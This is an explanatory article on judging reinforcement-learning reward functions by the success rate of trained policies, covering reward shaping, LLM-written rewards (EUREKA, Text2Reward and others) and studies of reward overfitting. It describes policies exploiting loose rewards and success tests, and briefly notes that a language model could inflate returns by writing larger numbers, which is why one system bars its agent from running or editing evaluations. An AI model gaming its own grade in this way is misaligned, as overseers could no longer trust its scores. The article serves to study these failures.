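# Judging a reward function by the success rate of the policy it trains

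## What is the difference between a reward, a success condition and the intended objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of the program's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Reward functions are hard to write, and designers commonly compare two candidates indirectly, by training a program on each, running it many times and counting the share of runs in which it does the task. This share is the success rate. How much it reveals about a reward function depends on three things that people often call "the goal" without distinguishing them: the reward, the test for success, and what the designer wants.

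### A robot arm, a ball and a hole

In *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated seven-jointed robot arm to push a ball into a hole in a table. The language model GPT-4 wrote the reward functions.

The *state* is the situation at one instant. In this task the reward function could use four features of the state: the positions of the gripper, the ball and the hole, and the velocity of the ball. An *action* is one command to the arm. After each action the simulator computes the next state, and the reward function returns a number. A *policy* is the rule that takes a state and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. In robotics it is usually a neural network, and training means changing the network's weights. Researchers call the record of states and actions from one run of the policy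 a *trajectory* or rollout.

The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return, and one that arrives after 500 steps adds less than 0.01. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end, and it favours policies that collect their rewards early. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. That policy is *optimal* only under the given reward function, and it may be useless for the job.

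### Three layers and two gaps

For the ball task, a designer might write a reward that grows as the ball gets closer to the hole. This is the *trained reward*, which the algorithm maximises. The *success condition* is a yes-or-no test of whether a whole trajectory gets the ball into the hole before time runs out. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, which here includes the ball in the hole, an unharmed table, no violent movement, and nothing else that the designer would object to on sight but never wrote down.

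The *reward–success gap* is the difference between the reward used in training and the success condition. Suppose the reward at each step is the ball's closeness to the hole, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a run lasts 200 steps unless the ball drops in, which ends it. A policy that brings the ball to the rim by step 50 and holds it there collects nearly 1 per step for the remaining 150 steps. A policy that sinks the ball at step 50 gets none of that reward. Discounting shrinks this advantage but doesn't remove it, so the policy with the higher return has a success rate of zero.

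The *success–intent gap* is the difference between the success condition and the intended objective. A policy that swats the ball across the table and drives the gripper into the wood meets the success condition as long as the ball drops in time. A slow, careful push that sinks the ball one second late counts as a failure, even though the designer might well prefer it.

Both gaps appear in the work of Song and colleagues. For the ball task, they gave GPT-4 a single goal, to push the ball so that it drops into the hole. GPT-4's first reward function led to a success rate of 0%. After five rounds of revision the rate was 93%, compared with 95% for a reward function that people had written. The goal and the four available quantities stayed the same throughout, so stating the goal clearly was evidently not enough to determine a good reward. Neither the goal nor the list of quantities mentioned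 damage to the table or the force of contact.

Their four-legged running robot shows the difference between the layers more clearly, because the formulas are explicit. The hand-written reward adds 1.5 times the forward speed to a small bonus for staying upright, then subtracts penalties for sideways drift and for turning. The success condition is a pass-or-fail test. After 0.8 seconds to get going, the robot must hold a speed of at least 2 metres per second until the fifth second, drift less than 2 metres sideways and keep its body at least half a metre up. Under GPT-4's first reward, the robot kept its balance at the expense of running and succeeded in 10% of runs. A revised reward raised this to 90%, but the robot still reached its speed through aggressive movements, which the success condition does not rule out. A further revision penalised these movements. Song and colleagues concede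 that their automatic evaluation cannot handle qualities that are hard to quantify, such as the robot's gait.

A success condition is the simplest kind of *task metric*, a score of behaviour that the designer keeps separate from the reward used to train the policy. Another task metric is the distance a humanoid robot walks before it falls. Much of the literature calls the task metric a *fitness function*.

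In principle, a single perfect reward function could close both gaps. The field commonly assumes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that, even under this hypothesis, the signal is still hard to find in practice. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also shows that some tasks have no reward function of the standard kind, which depends only on the current step.

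### Why designers seldom train on the success condition alone

The gap between reward and success would disappear if the designer used the success condition as the reward, giving 1 when the ball drops and 0 at every other moment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend something close to this in the field's standard textbook. They write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely follow this advice and that the textbook departs from it in one example by adding a bonus for exploration.

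But such a reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained policy moves the arm almost randomly. If random movement sinks the ball once in 10,000 runs, nearly every trajectory in early training has a return of exactly zero, so the algorithm, which works by comparing returns, has almost no differences to learn from. Even when the ball goes in, a single 1 at the end does not indicate which of several hundred actions mattered. A *dense* reward, such as the ball's closeness to the hole, is higher for a slightly better push, so the algorithm can improve the policy from the start.

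*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) shows how badly rewarding the task metric directly can work. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid of three corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, invisible until the bird reaches it, and whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in another corridor. The task metric is the number of worms eaten. When the reward was 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average over its lifetime. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward found put most of its weight on doing things the bird had not done recently and only a little on eating, and with it the bird ate 408.7.

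Sparsity only partly explains that result. The bird planned with a learned model that treated the bird's observations as complete, so the model predicted worms where the bird had already eaten them, and the bird got stuck. A better learner might have coped with the sparse reward. Booth and colleagues note that in another small grid world, algorithms can often learn from the plain task metric, though more slowly. The case against sparse rewards is practical, and it is strongest when a random policy has almost no chance of success, as with a robot arm.

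### Reward shaping

The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, in which the designer adds intermediate rewards so that the policy learns faster. These additions can change which policy is optimal. Klassen (2016) illustrates this in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a bicycle that moves along a short row of positions, receiving −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 for every move towards the goal, so a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. The bicycle now gains 1 with every round trip between two positions, and without discounting it earns more by repeating that trip for ever than by reaching the goal.

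This happened in a 1998 bicycle simulation by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, which Klassen quotes. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and their simulated cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and pays the learner for changes in it:

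r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward, s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. For the arm, Φ could be minus the distance from the ball to the hole. For the bicycle, Φ could rise by 3 with each position nearer the goal. A move forward then gives a reward of 2, as before, but a move back gives −4, so a round trip totals −2, the same as under the original reward.

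The reason this works in general is a cancellation. Over a whole trajectory, the added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. If the last term is zero, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. A policy has no influence on where it starts, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. In an endless run, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. In a run that stops, the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final state, including when the run stops because time runs out.

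So with a reward of 1 for sinking the ball and a potential based on distance, parking the ball at the rim is no longer a good strategy. The shaping gives the learner a head start. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of future return already include Φ. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a bad potential wastes exploration and slows learning but doesn't change the optimal policy, whereas any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes it in at least one environment. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state, which is more or less the solution to the designer's original problem.

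According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robot learning have used simpler, direct shaping terms like those in the running robot's reward, which lack the guarantee. In these systems reward and success can still differ, so somebody has to check what the trained policy does. The guarantee also applies only to the optimal policy, which training may stop long before finding, or may be unable to find at all. Singh and colleagues make this objection about their worm-eating bird, which needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently.

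### The reward design problem

If the optimal policy is out of reach, a designer can ask a different question: which reward leads this particular learner to do best? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned that question into a definition, which they extended the following year. It has four ingredients: a learning agent A, including its algorithm and settings; a space R of reward functions that the agent could use; a distribution over environments; and a fitness function F that maps the history h of the agent's life to a number. The optimal reward function is

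r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when A learns with reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and E is the average over environments and histories.

Their first example shows that r* need not closely resemble F. An agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best reward based only on hunger penalised thirst, although thirst is not part of the fitness function. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent kept drinking and seldom ate.

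Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) restate the definition for robotics as the *reward design problem* in their paper on *EUREKA*, a system in which GPT-4 writes reward functions as code. Given a model of the world, a space of rewards, a learning algorithm and a fitness function, the task is to find the reward whose trained policy has the highest fitness. This differs slightly from the 2009 definition, in which Singh and colleagues score the agent's whole life, including its clumsy early attempts. Ma and colleagues score only the policy that comes out of training.

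Both versions judge a reward only by how well the behaviour it produces scores on F. Judging a reward by its policy's success rate is the special case in which F is a yes-or-no success condition. Both versions also take F as given. That is reasonable in the evolutionary setting Singh and colleagues had in mind, where fitness stands for reproductive success and nobody has to write it down. In robotics, somebody has to write F, usually the same person who struggles to write the reward. Ma and colleagues call F the "ground truth", and on 20 of their 29 tasks it is a success indicator. If F is such an indicator for the ball task, an arm that dents the table while sinking the ball has full fitness. A reward function can therefore solve the reward design problem perfectly without narrowing the success–intent gap.

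## How and why is a reward function judged by its policy's success rate?

Designers can seldom tell from a reward function's code how a robot trained on it will behave, so they train a policy and look at the result. In the autumn of 2023, two groups automated this process. Each had GPT-4 write a reward function, trained a policy on it in a simulator, and judged the reward function by scoring the policy's behaviour. GPT-4 is now outdated, but researchers who automate reward design still judge reward functions this way in 2026.

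### From prompt to verdict

Song and colleagues, who worked with the ball-pushing arm and the four-legged running robot, give GPT-4 a four-part prompt that describes the robot and its surroundings, states the goals, lists the quantities the reward may use, and sets some rules. The prompt contains no sample rewards, because the researchers doubted that any one example would suit every robot. GPT-4 then writes a reward function, usually a weighted sum of several terms.

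Song and colleagues then train a policy on this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They run the trained policy 100 times from random starting states. A program computes the success rate from these 100 trajectories, along with average speeds, distances and similar measurements. GPT-4 receives all of this and a summary of the training run, but the verdict depends only on the success rate. If it exceeds 95%, the reward counts as "good" and the loop ends. Otherwise it counts as "bad" and GPT-4 writes a new one, up to five times.

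Song and colleagues judge a reward function by success rate alone because the other measurements mean something different in every task. An average forward speed of 0.1 metres per second is a failure for a runner and irrelevant to an arm that balances a ball, so no single cut-off for speed would work. They call success rate a "general and task-agnostic criterion", since the same share of successful runs can serve as the cut-off in every task.

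In the ball-pushing task, for example, GPT-4's first reward had three terms: the ball's distance from the hole, its speed towards the hole, and the gripper's distance from the ball. Over five revisions, GPT-4 raised the weight on the first term tenfold and cut the weight on the second from 0.4 to 0.1. The success rates in the experiment log were 0%, 0%, 10%, 82%, 90% and 91%. The last reward was still "bad" by the 95% rule, and the loop stopped only because it had used up its five revisions.

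### The success condition in symbols

To test a trajectory automatically, Song and colleagues need a condition that a program can check. They write it in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. In slightly simplified notation, the condition for the running robot is:

φ ≡ □[0.8, 5](v ≥ 2) ∧ □[0, 5](|y| ≤ 2 ∧ z ≥ 0.5)

The condition is named φ, and ≡ means "stands for". The robot's forward speed is v, in metres per second. Its sideways position is y, in metres from the line it should follow. The vertical bars drop the sign, so drifting left counts the same as drifting right. The height of its body is z. The box □ means "at every moment", and the two numbers after it are the start and end of the period in seconds. The wedge ∧ means "and".

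Together the symbols restate the robot's pass-or-fail test of speed, drift and height, with its 0.8 seconds to get going. A program takes one recorded trajectory, checks each inequality at each time step and returns true or false. The success rate is then

SR = (number of trajectories for which φ is true) / 100

The box makes the test strict because the robot must meet the conditions throughout the run. A robot that runs at 3 metres per second fails if it slows to 1.9 for a tenth of a second, and so does one that falls over at 4.9 seconds. Under GPT-4's first reward, the robot averaged 2.52 metres per second, above the required 2, but only 10% of runs passed because few stayed above 2 throughout.

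Signal Temporal Logic has a second operator, the diamond ◇, which means "at some moment". For the task of walking to a target, the condition includes ◇[0, 5](d ≤ 0.5), where d is the distance to the target. One instant within half a metre is enough. The choice between a box and a diamond can matter more than any of the numbers. (The logic can also express by how much a trajectory passes or fails, but Song and colleagues use only the yes-or-no version.)

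It is easy to make small mistakes in such formulas. The running condition in the paper's main text omits the vertical bars around y, which the appendix includes. Without them, the condition would let the robot veer without limit to one side.

### Results on nine tasks

Song and colleagues compared three rewards for each task: GPT-4's first attempt, the reward at the end of the loop, and a human-written reward from earlier papers or benchmarks. They trained a policy with each reward using the same PPO settings, which they had tuned to suit the human reward.

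| Robot | Task | First reward | Final reward | Human reward | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Catching a ball | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Arm | Balancing a ball | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Arm | Pushing a ball into a hole | 0% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
| Four-legged robot | Walking at a set speed | 0% | 96% | 92% | 3 |
| Four-legged robot | Running | 10% | 98% | 95% | 2 |
| Four-legged robot | Walking to a target | 0% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
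| Quadcopter | Hovering | 0% | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Quadcopter | Flying through wind | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadcopter | Flying at a set speed | 0% | 99% | 91% | 3 |

The first rewards either worked perfectly or hardly at all. GPT-4 got two of the arm's tasks right on the first try and needed feedback for all the other tasks. Its final rewards beat the human ones on six tasks, tied on two and lost narrowly on ball pushing, although Song and colleagues write that its rewards matched or surpassed the human ones on every task. Their experiment log also differs slightly from their table, with 91% instead of 93% for ball pushing and 10% instead of 0% for the first hovering reward.

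The 95% threshold is only a convenient point at which to stop the loop. Four of the nine human rewards fall below it, so the loop would have sent them back for revision. Differences of two or three points are too small to take seriously with 100 runs each. But the jumps from 0% to above 90% are far too large to be chance, and they show that a success rate can separate a reward that works from one that doesn't.

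### EUREKA's search

EUREKA, Ma and colleagues' system, works on a larger scale and has no fixed pass mark. It gives GPT-4 the part of the simulator's source code that describes the robot and its surroundings, plus a sentence or two about the task, and asks for a reward function in Python. GPT-4 writes 16 candidates independently. Many first attempts crash, but all 16 are unlikely to. If each had a 70% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash about three times in a thousand. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one candidate in the first batch ran.

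PPO trains one policy on each working candidate, and the task metric scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the round's best candidate with a written report on its training, and proposes 16 variations on it. After five rounds, the search returns the candidate with the highest score from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, covering up to 400 reward functions. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

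For the final comparison, they trained five new policies on each winning reward. They saved ten snapshots of each policy during training, took the best score, and averaged these best scores over the five runs. They evaluated the human rewards the same way. Picking the best snapshot somewhat inflates every reward's score, because a policy that learns the task and later loses the ability still gets credit for its best snapshot.

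The 29 tasks come from two public benchmarks. In the twenty from Bi-DexHands, a pair of simulated human-like hands throws, catches, stacks, pours or opens things, and Ma and colleagues report a success rate for each of these tasks. For the other nine, from the Isaac Gym simulator, they use a metric that fits the task, such as how long a pole stays balanced on a cart or how far a quadcopter is from its target.

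EUREKA's rewards equalled or beat the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. According to the abstract, EUREKA "outperforms" human experts on 83% of the tasks, so that figure seems to include ties. Some of the gains are very large. For pouring from a kettle into a bucket, the human reward led to a success rate of 11%. When Ma and colleagues gave EUREKA that reward as a starting point, one round of revision raised the rate to 91%.

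Averaging over Isaac Gym tasks is harder, since seconds of balance and metres from a target have no common unit. Ma and colleagues convert each score to a *human-normalised score*:

(M − S) / |H − S|

Here M is the task metric value reached by a policy trained on the new reward, H is the value reached with the human reward, and S is the value reached by training directly on the metric. A score of 0 means the new reward does no better than training on the metric itself, and 1 means it does as well as the human reward. EUREKA's average over all 29 tasks was 52% above the human level. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to the range from 0 to 3 because a few tasks had enormous values.

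### The same yardstick in later work

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used success rates to judge reward functions for 17 other manipulation tasks, such as picking up a cube or opening a drawer. They described the environment to GPT-4 as a short hierarchy of Python classes and asked for a dense reward. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 cut the share of faulty rewards from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of the 17 tasks, policies trained on these rewards had success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those of policies trained on expert-written rewards.

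Their six locomotion tasks are more unusual. For example, a one-legged robot had to do a backflip, and a four-legged one had to wave a leg. No expert rewards existed for these tasks, so Xie and colleagues watched videos of 100 runs per task and agreed among themselves which runs succeeded. The success rates were between 94% and 100%. A success rate therefore doesn't need a formula, only a person or program that judges whether each run succeeded. But people who judge their own system are not neutral, and while watching 600 videos is feasible at the end of a project, it isn't feasible for each of 400 candidate rewards.

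By 2026 researchers had moved from asking whether language models can write good rewards to asking how to find them with fewer training runs. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces EUREKA's round-by-round selection with a tree search, in which each node is a reward function and new rewards branch off from promising old ones. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a stock of reusable reward terms and recombines them in each round. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) gives a language-model agent the complete record of past rewards and scores and lets it decide what to try next. All three use Ma and colleagues' statement of the reward design problem and still grade rewards by success rates on the two-handed tasks.

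Success rate is only one such metric. When Li and colleagues tested their system, ARBO, they also used an official competition score for a power grid, the average delay of vehicles for traffic lights, and the error in following a commanded speed for walking robots. Success rate is the usual choice when a task has a definite end, as most manipulation tasks do.

Policies trained with ARBO's rewards had an average success rate of 91.8% on ten two-handed tasks. Policies trained directly on the success check reached 1.4%, so good rewards matter on these tasks. Li and colleagues report a 29.9% advantage over the average of five rival search methods. ARBO's relative gain over the best of them, EUREKA, which reached 79.2%, is about 16%.

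RF-Agent was one of the five and averaged 70.7%, well below EUREKA. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite order in their own experiments, which allowed 512 candidate rewards per task instead of 128 and used a different language model. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the tasks have the same names.

These systems also show a weakness of the success rate as a guide for improvement. A designer can use it to tell which of two rewards is better, but not what is wrong with the worse one. Ma and colleagues normally give GPT-4 a report that lists how each term of the reward developed during training. When they cut the report down to the task metric alone, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. Early in a search on a hard task, the success rate may not even rank the candidates, because all of them score zero. Gao and colleagues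 therefore have the language model estimate how likely each reward is to produce an expert policy. They use the estimate to help decide which branch to explore, and reduce its weight as the search proceeds. Liu and colleagues measure how closely each term of a reward rises and falls with the task score during training, and use this to weight the terms. All three groups still choose the best reward by the task metric, and use the other information to help write the next candidate.

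Judging a reward function this way is also slow. According to Li and colleagues, one evaluation takes hours on realistic control tasks and a full search takes hundreds of hours, nearly all of it spent training policies. They accept the long run times because they believe a reward function's quality shows only in the policy it produces.

### The case for success rate

Comparing rewards by the returns they yield would be cheaper, since the training algorithm computes returns anyway. But each reward function sets its own scale. If a designer multiplies a reward by ten, the return of every trajectory rises tenfold:

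10r₁ + γ·10r₂ + γ²·10r₃ + … = 10G

Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies or which one is optimal, but a designer who compared returns would conclude that the new reward function is ten times better. Similarly, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the undiscounted return of a 300-step run by 300, whatever the robot does. A language model told to raise the return could do so by writing larger numbers into the reward function.

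In the logs of Song and colleagues, for example, when GPT-4 revised the hovering reward for the second time, the average return fell from 342 to 243 while the success rate rose from 90% to 98%. The final reward for the running robot has an average return of 3,274, more than 13 times that of the final hovering reward, but their success rates are identical.

Scoring every policy with the same reward function, such as the human expert's, would avoid the problem. But the expert's reward would then be the task metric, and its weights would decide every comparison. If it gave 1.5 per unit of speed and 0.2 for balance, a policy could win by running faster, even if it fell more often. A success condition also contains arbitrary numbers, but people can understand and debate them. Most engineers could say whether 2 metres per second is a sensible minimum speed for a running robot, but few could judge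 a weight of 1.5.

Success rate is also measured the same way whether the reward function is a single line of code, a long program or a neural network, and whether a person or a language model wrote it. This is an advantage because rewards that look very different can lead to equally good behaviour. Potential-based shaping, for example, can change the reward at nearly every step without changing the ranking of policies.

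EUREKA describes high-scoring rewards that would have been rejected if judged by their resemblance to an expert's. Ma and colleagues calculated the EUREKA reward and the human reward at each step of a policy's training on the EUREKA reward, then computed the correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if the rewards rise and fall in perfect proportion and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. Most EUREKA rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, with lower correlations on harder tasks and negative ones in a few cases. One reward for turning an object in a robot hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward and a normalised score of 1.45. One for opening a cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 and a normalised score of 11.98.

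The second case is less impressive than it looks because the human reward for the cabinet was poor. When Gao and colleagues reran the task, the human reward scored 0.11 on a metric that, in EUREKA, records whether the cabinet is open far enough. Training directly on that metric scored 0.04, and their own best reward scored 0.79. The denominator of the normalised score is the difference between the first two results, only 0.07, so 0.79 becomes a normalised score of nearly 11. This task alone doubles their average normalised score on seven Isaac Gym tasks, from 1.34 to 2.68. It is not very surprising that a reward can beat a weak reference reward while disagreeing with it, but only training a policy showed that the reward which looked wrong was the better one.

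The same example shows why a common unit is useful. A rise from 11% to 79% needs no conversion and is much harder to misread than "eleven times the human improvement". Success rates run from 0% to 100% on every task, so a few weak baselines cannot dominate an average as they do with normalised scores.

A program can check thousands of trajectories against a formula in moments, so it can grade 400 rewards per task without anyone watching a video.

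The last argument for using the success rate is that it is independent of the reward. If the return were the grade, each reward would in effect determine its own grade. The success condition is defined separately, so changing the reward can raise the grade only by changing what the policy does. Li and colleagues enforce this separation in software. Their agent can write rewards and read past scores, but it cannot run the evaluation itself or edit the record of results. Even so, a system that keeps the best of several hundred candidates selects for whatever the success condition measures, including its flaws, and partly for luck.

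### How task-agnostic is it?

Success rate is "task-agnostic" in its unit and arithmetic, since it is always the share of trajectories that pass, whether the task involves an arm, a quadcopter or a backflip. But the test for passing differs between tasks, and somebody has to write it. Song and colleagues wrote a formula for each of their nine tasks, and only the two for hovering and for flying through wind are the same apart from the surroundings.

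Each formula involves choices that the task description leaves open. A caught ball has to stay within 10 centimetres of the bottom of the container from the third second to the thirtieth, while a balanced ball may be up to 25 centimetres from the centre of the tray. GPT-4's instructions for the running robot were to run as fast as possible, but the success condition requires only 2 metres per second. The robot trained on the final reward averages 3.76 metres per second, and one that ran at 2.1 would have just as high a success rate.

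The hovering condition departs further from its task. GPT-4's instructions were that the quadcopter should fly to a target position and then hover there. The condition is

◇[0, 30](d ≤ 0.2) ∧ □[0, 30](0.5 ≤ z ≤ 5)

where d is the distance to the target and z the height, both in metres. Because of the diamond, the quadcopter has to be within 20 centimetres of the target at only one moment in 30 seconds. One that shot past the target and never returned would pass, provided that it stayed between the two heights. To require actual hovering, the first part could read ◇[0, 25]□[0, 5](d ≤ 0.2), which means that at some moment in the first 25 seconds a period of five seconds begins during which the quadcopter stays close. So the 98% for hovering is, strictly speaking, a success rate for reaching a point.

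The success test for ball pushing is similarly loose. It checks whether the ball comes within 12 centimetres of the hole's centre, but not whether it drops in. A ball that stops at the rim could pass, depending on the size of the hole and where the simulator places its centre. The human reward for the same task does account for the drop, adding a large bonus when the ball is near the hole and below the level of the table.

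Users of a benchmark seldom notice this work, because the benchmark's designers have already done it. Gao, Liu, Li and their colleagues could all use ready-made tests for the two-handed tasks, which largely explains why success rate is so convenient in research. A designer with a new task has no such test and must make all these decisions alone.

The tests also differ in difficulty, even though they share a unit. In Bi-DexHands, a thrown object has to end up within 3 centimetres of its goal, while a block that belongs in a bucket may be up to 20 centimetres away. Li and colleagues weight ten tasks equally when they average their success rates into 91.8%, but a slightly stricter or looser tolerance on any task would shift that result. Comparing two rewards on the same task is more robust because the test is the same for both.

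The wording of the success test can affect how bad a reward looks. GPT-4's first reward for the running robot scored 10% because the test required the speed to stay above 2 metres per second at every moment. In the same 100 runs, the robot stayed on its feet 82% of the time and kept to its line 90% of the time, and its average speed was high enough. If Song and colleagues had tested average speed instead, the same policy could have scored as much as 82%.

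## Does a high success rate reflect the reward or the training set-up?

A policy's success rate depends on the reward function, but also on the training algorithm, its settings, the length of training, the environment and the random seed. Booth and colleagues call the algorithm, its settings and the environment together the *learning context*. They tested whether reward functions that do well in one learning context also do well in another, and found almost no relationship.

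### The same rewards with different learners

Their test bed, Hungry Thirsty, is a variant of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water, and the task metric is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Each run lasts 200 steps. A meal prevents hunger for only one step, and at each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, which stops it from eating until it drinks.

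A reward function in this world is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously pay the agent to stay at the water. That left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Then they repeated the experiment with other discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate is how far each new experience shifts the estimates.)

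One of these reward functions gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 the rest of the time. Averaged over all of training, agents trained on it were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99. Each average comes from 1,000 further training runs, so luck can't explain the difference.

Booth and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.04 to 0.12 between different discount factors and 0.11 between the two learning rates. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two settings rank two rewards in the same order 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

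Changing the algorithm had much the same effect. This comparison covered Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, DDQN and A2C). Neural networks take longer to train, so it included only 107 reward functions, all written by people and all with the correct optimal policy in easy layouts of the grid. The rank correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, except for PPO and A2C, which are closely related and had a correlation of 0.25. The plain task metric was the best reward function for both PPO and A2C. In each of the other five pairings, the two algorithms had different best reward functions.

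The most extreme case was a reward that gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty, 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.1 for being both. Agents trained on it with DDQN were fed for 232,055 steps over 5,000 runs, or about 46 steps per run. With A2C they were fed for 107 steps in total, or about one step every 47 runs. A designer who used A2C would have rejected this reward.

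Booth and colleagues then trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The averages were now roughly 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was real but only about half as large, as expected given that they had chosen this reward for its unusually large gap. Noise probably lowers the rank correlations too, because each score averages only ten training runs, and rewards of about equal quality would swap places in the ranking even if the set-up stayed the same. Hungry Thirsty is also a single, very simple task. Still, the repeated experiments leave little doubt that the set-up can determine whether a reward looks excellent or useless.

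### What it means to overfit a reward

In ordinary machine learning, a model is overfitted if it does well on its training examples at the expense of new ones. Booth and colleagues carry the idea over to rewards, with learning contexts in place of examples. Let M be the task metric, D₁ the contexts in which the designer tested the reward, and D the wider range of contexts that matter. A reward r₁ is *overfitted* to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

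E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]  and  E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

where E[M | r, D] is the average task metric of policies trained on r in contexts from D. So r₁ wins where the designer looked and loses overall.

Whether a reward is overfitted depends on D, which the definition lets the designer choose. The definition also has no minimum margin. If r₁ scores 95 in the tested context and 80 elsewhere, while r₂ scores 94 and 81, then r₁ counts as overfitted even though the choice between them hardly matters. A search through hundreds of similar rewards will nearly always return a winner that is overfitted in this weak sense, so the size of the loss elsewhere is more informative than whether the reward counts as overfitted.

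### Thirty practitioners

To see whether people overfit rewards in practice, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour each to solve Hungry Thirsty. Participants could choose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus. On average, participants tried 4.1 different reward functions. All but one participant added shaping, although the task didn't require it.

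Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. This figure uses a looser test than the formal definition. A participant counted as overfitting if one of their discarded rewards clearly beat the final one with PPO, DDQN or A2C at standard settings. The test did not require the final reward to be better in the participant's own set-up, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly without overfitting.

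One participant discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The submitted reward's values had roughly similar proportions but were up to 150 times larger. Rewards that large can easily destabilize neural network training, which probably explains much of the lower score.

The study also tested whether the submitted rewards were correct. For each layout, with food and water in either adjacent or opposite corners, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for the submitted reward without using the participant's learning algorithm. They then checked whether this policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the task metric did. In the easy layouts, where food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed in the hardest layout.

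One of the rewards that failed gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. On the smaller of the two grids, the food is three to nine steps from the water. With a 10% chance of thirst per step, the agent has a 73% chance of covering three steps before it gets thirsty, but only a 39% chance of covering nine. When the food is far away, the agent does better by staying near the water and collecting 0.5 per step. The participant who wrote this reward had warned of this danger during the session.

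Most participants (83%) designed their rewards by ranking situations from worst to best and giving each a number to match. This approach ignores how rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider it the main cause of incorrect rewards. For example, being hungry but not thirsty is better than being hungry and thirsty, but if its reward is positive, the agent can collect that reward 200 times in a row.

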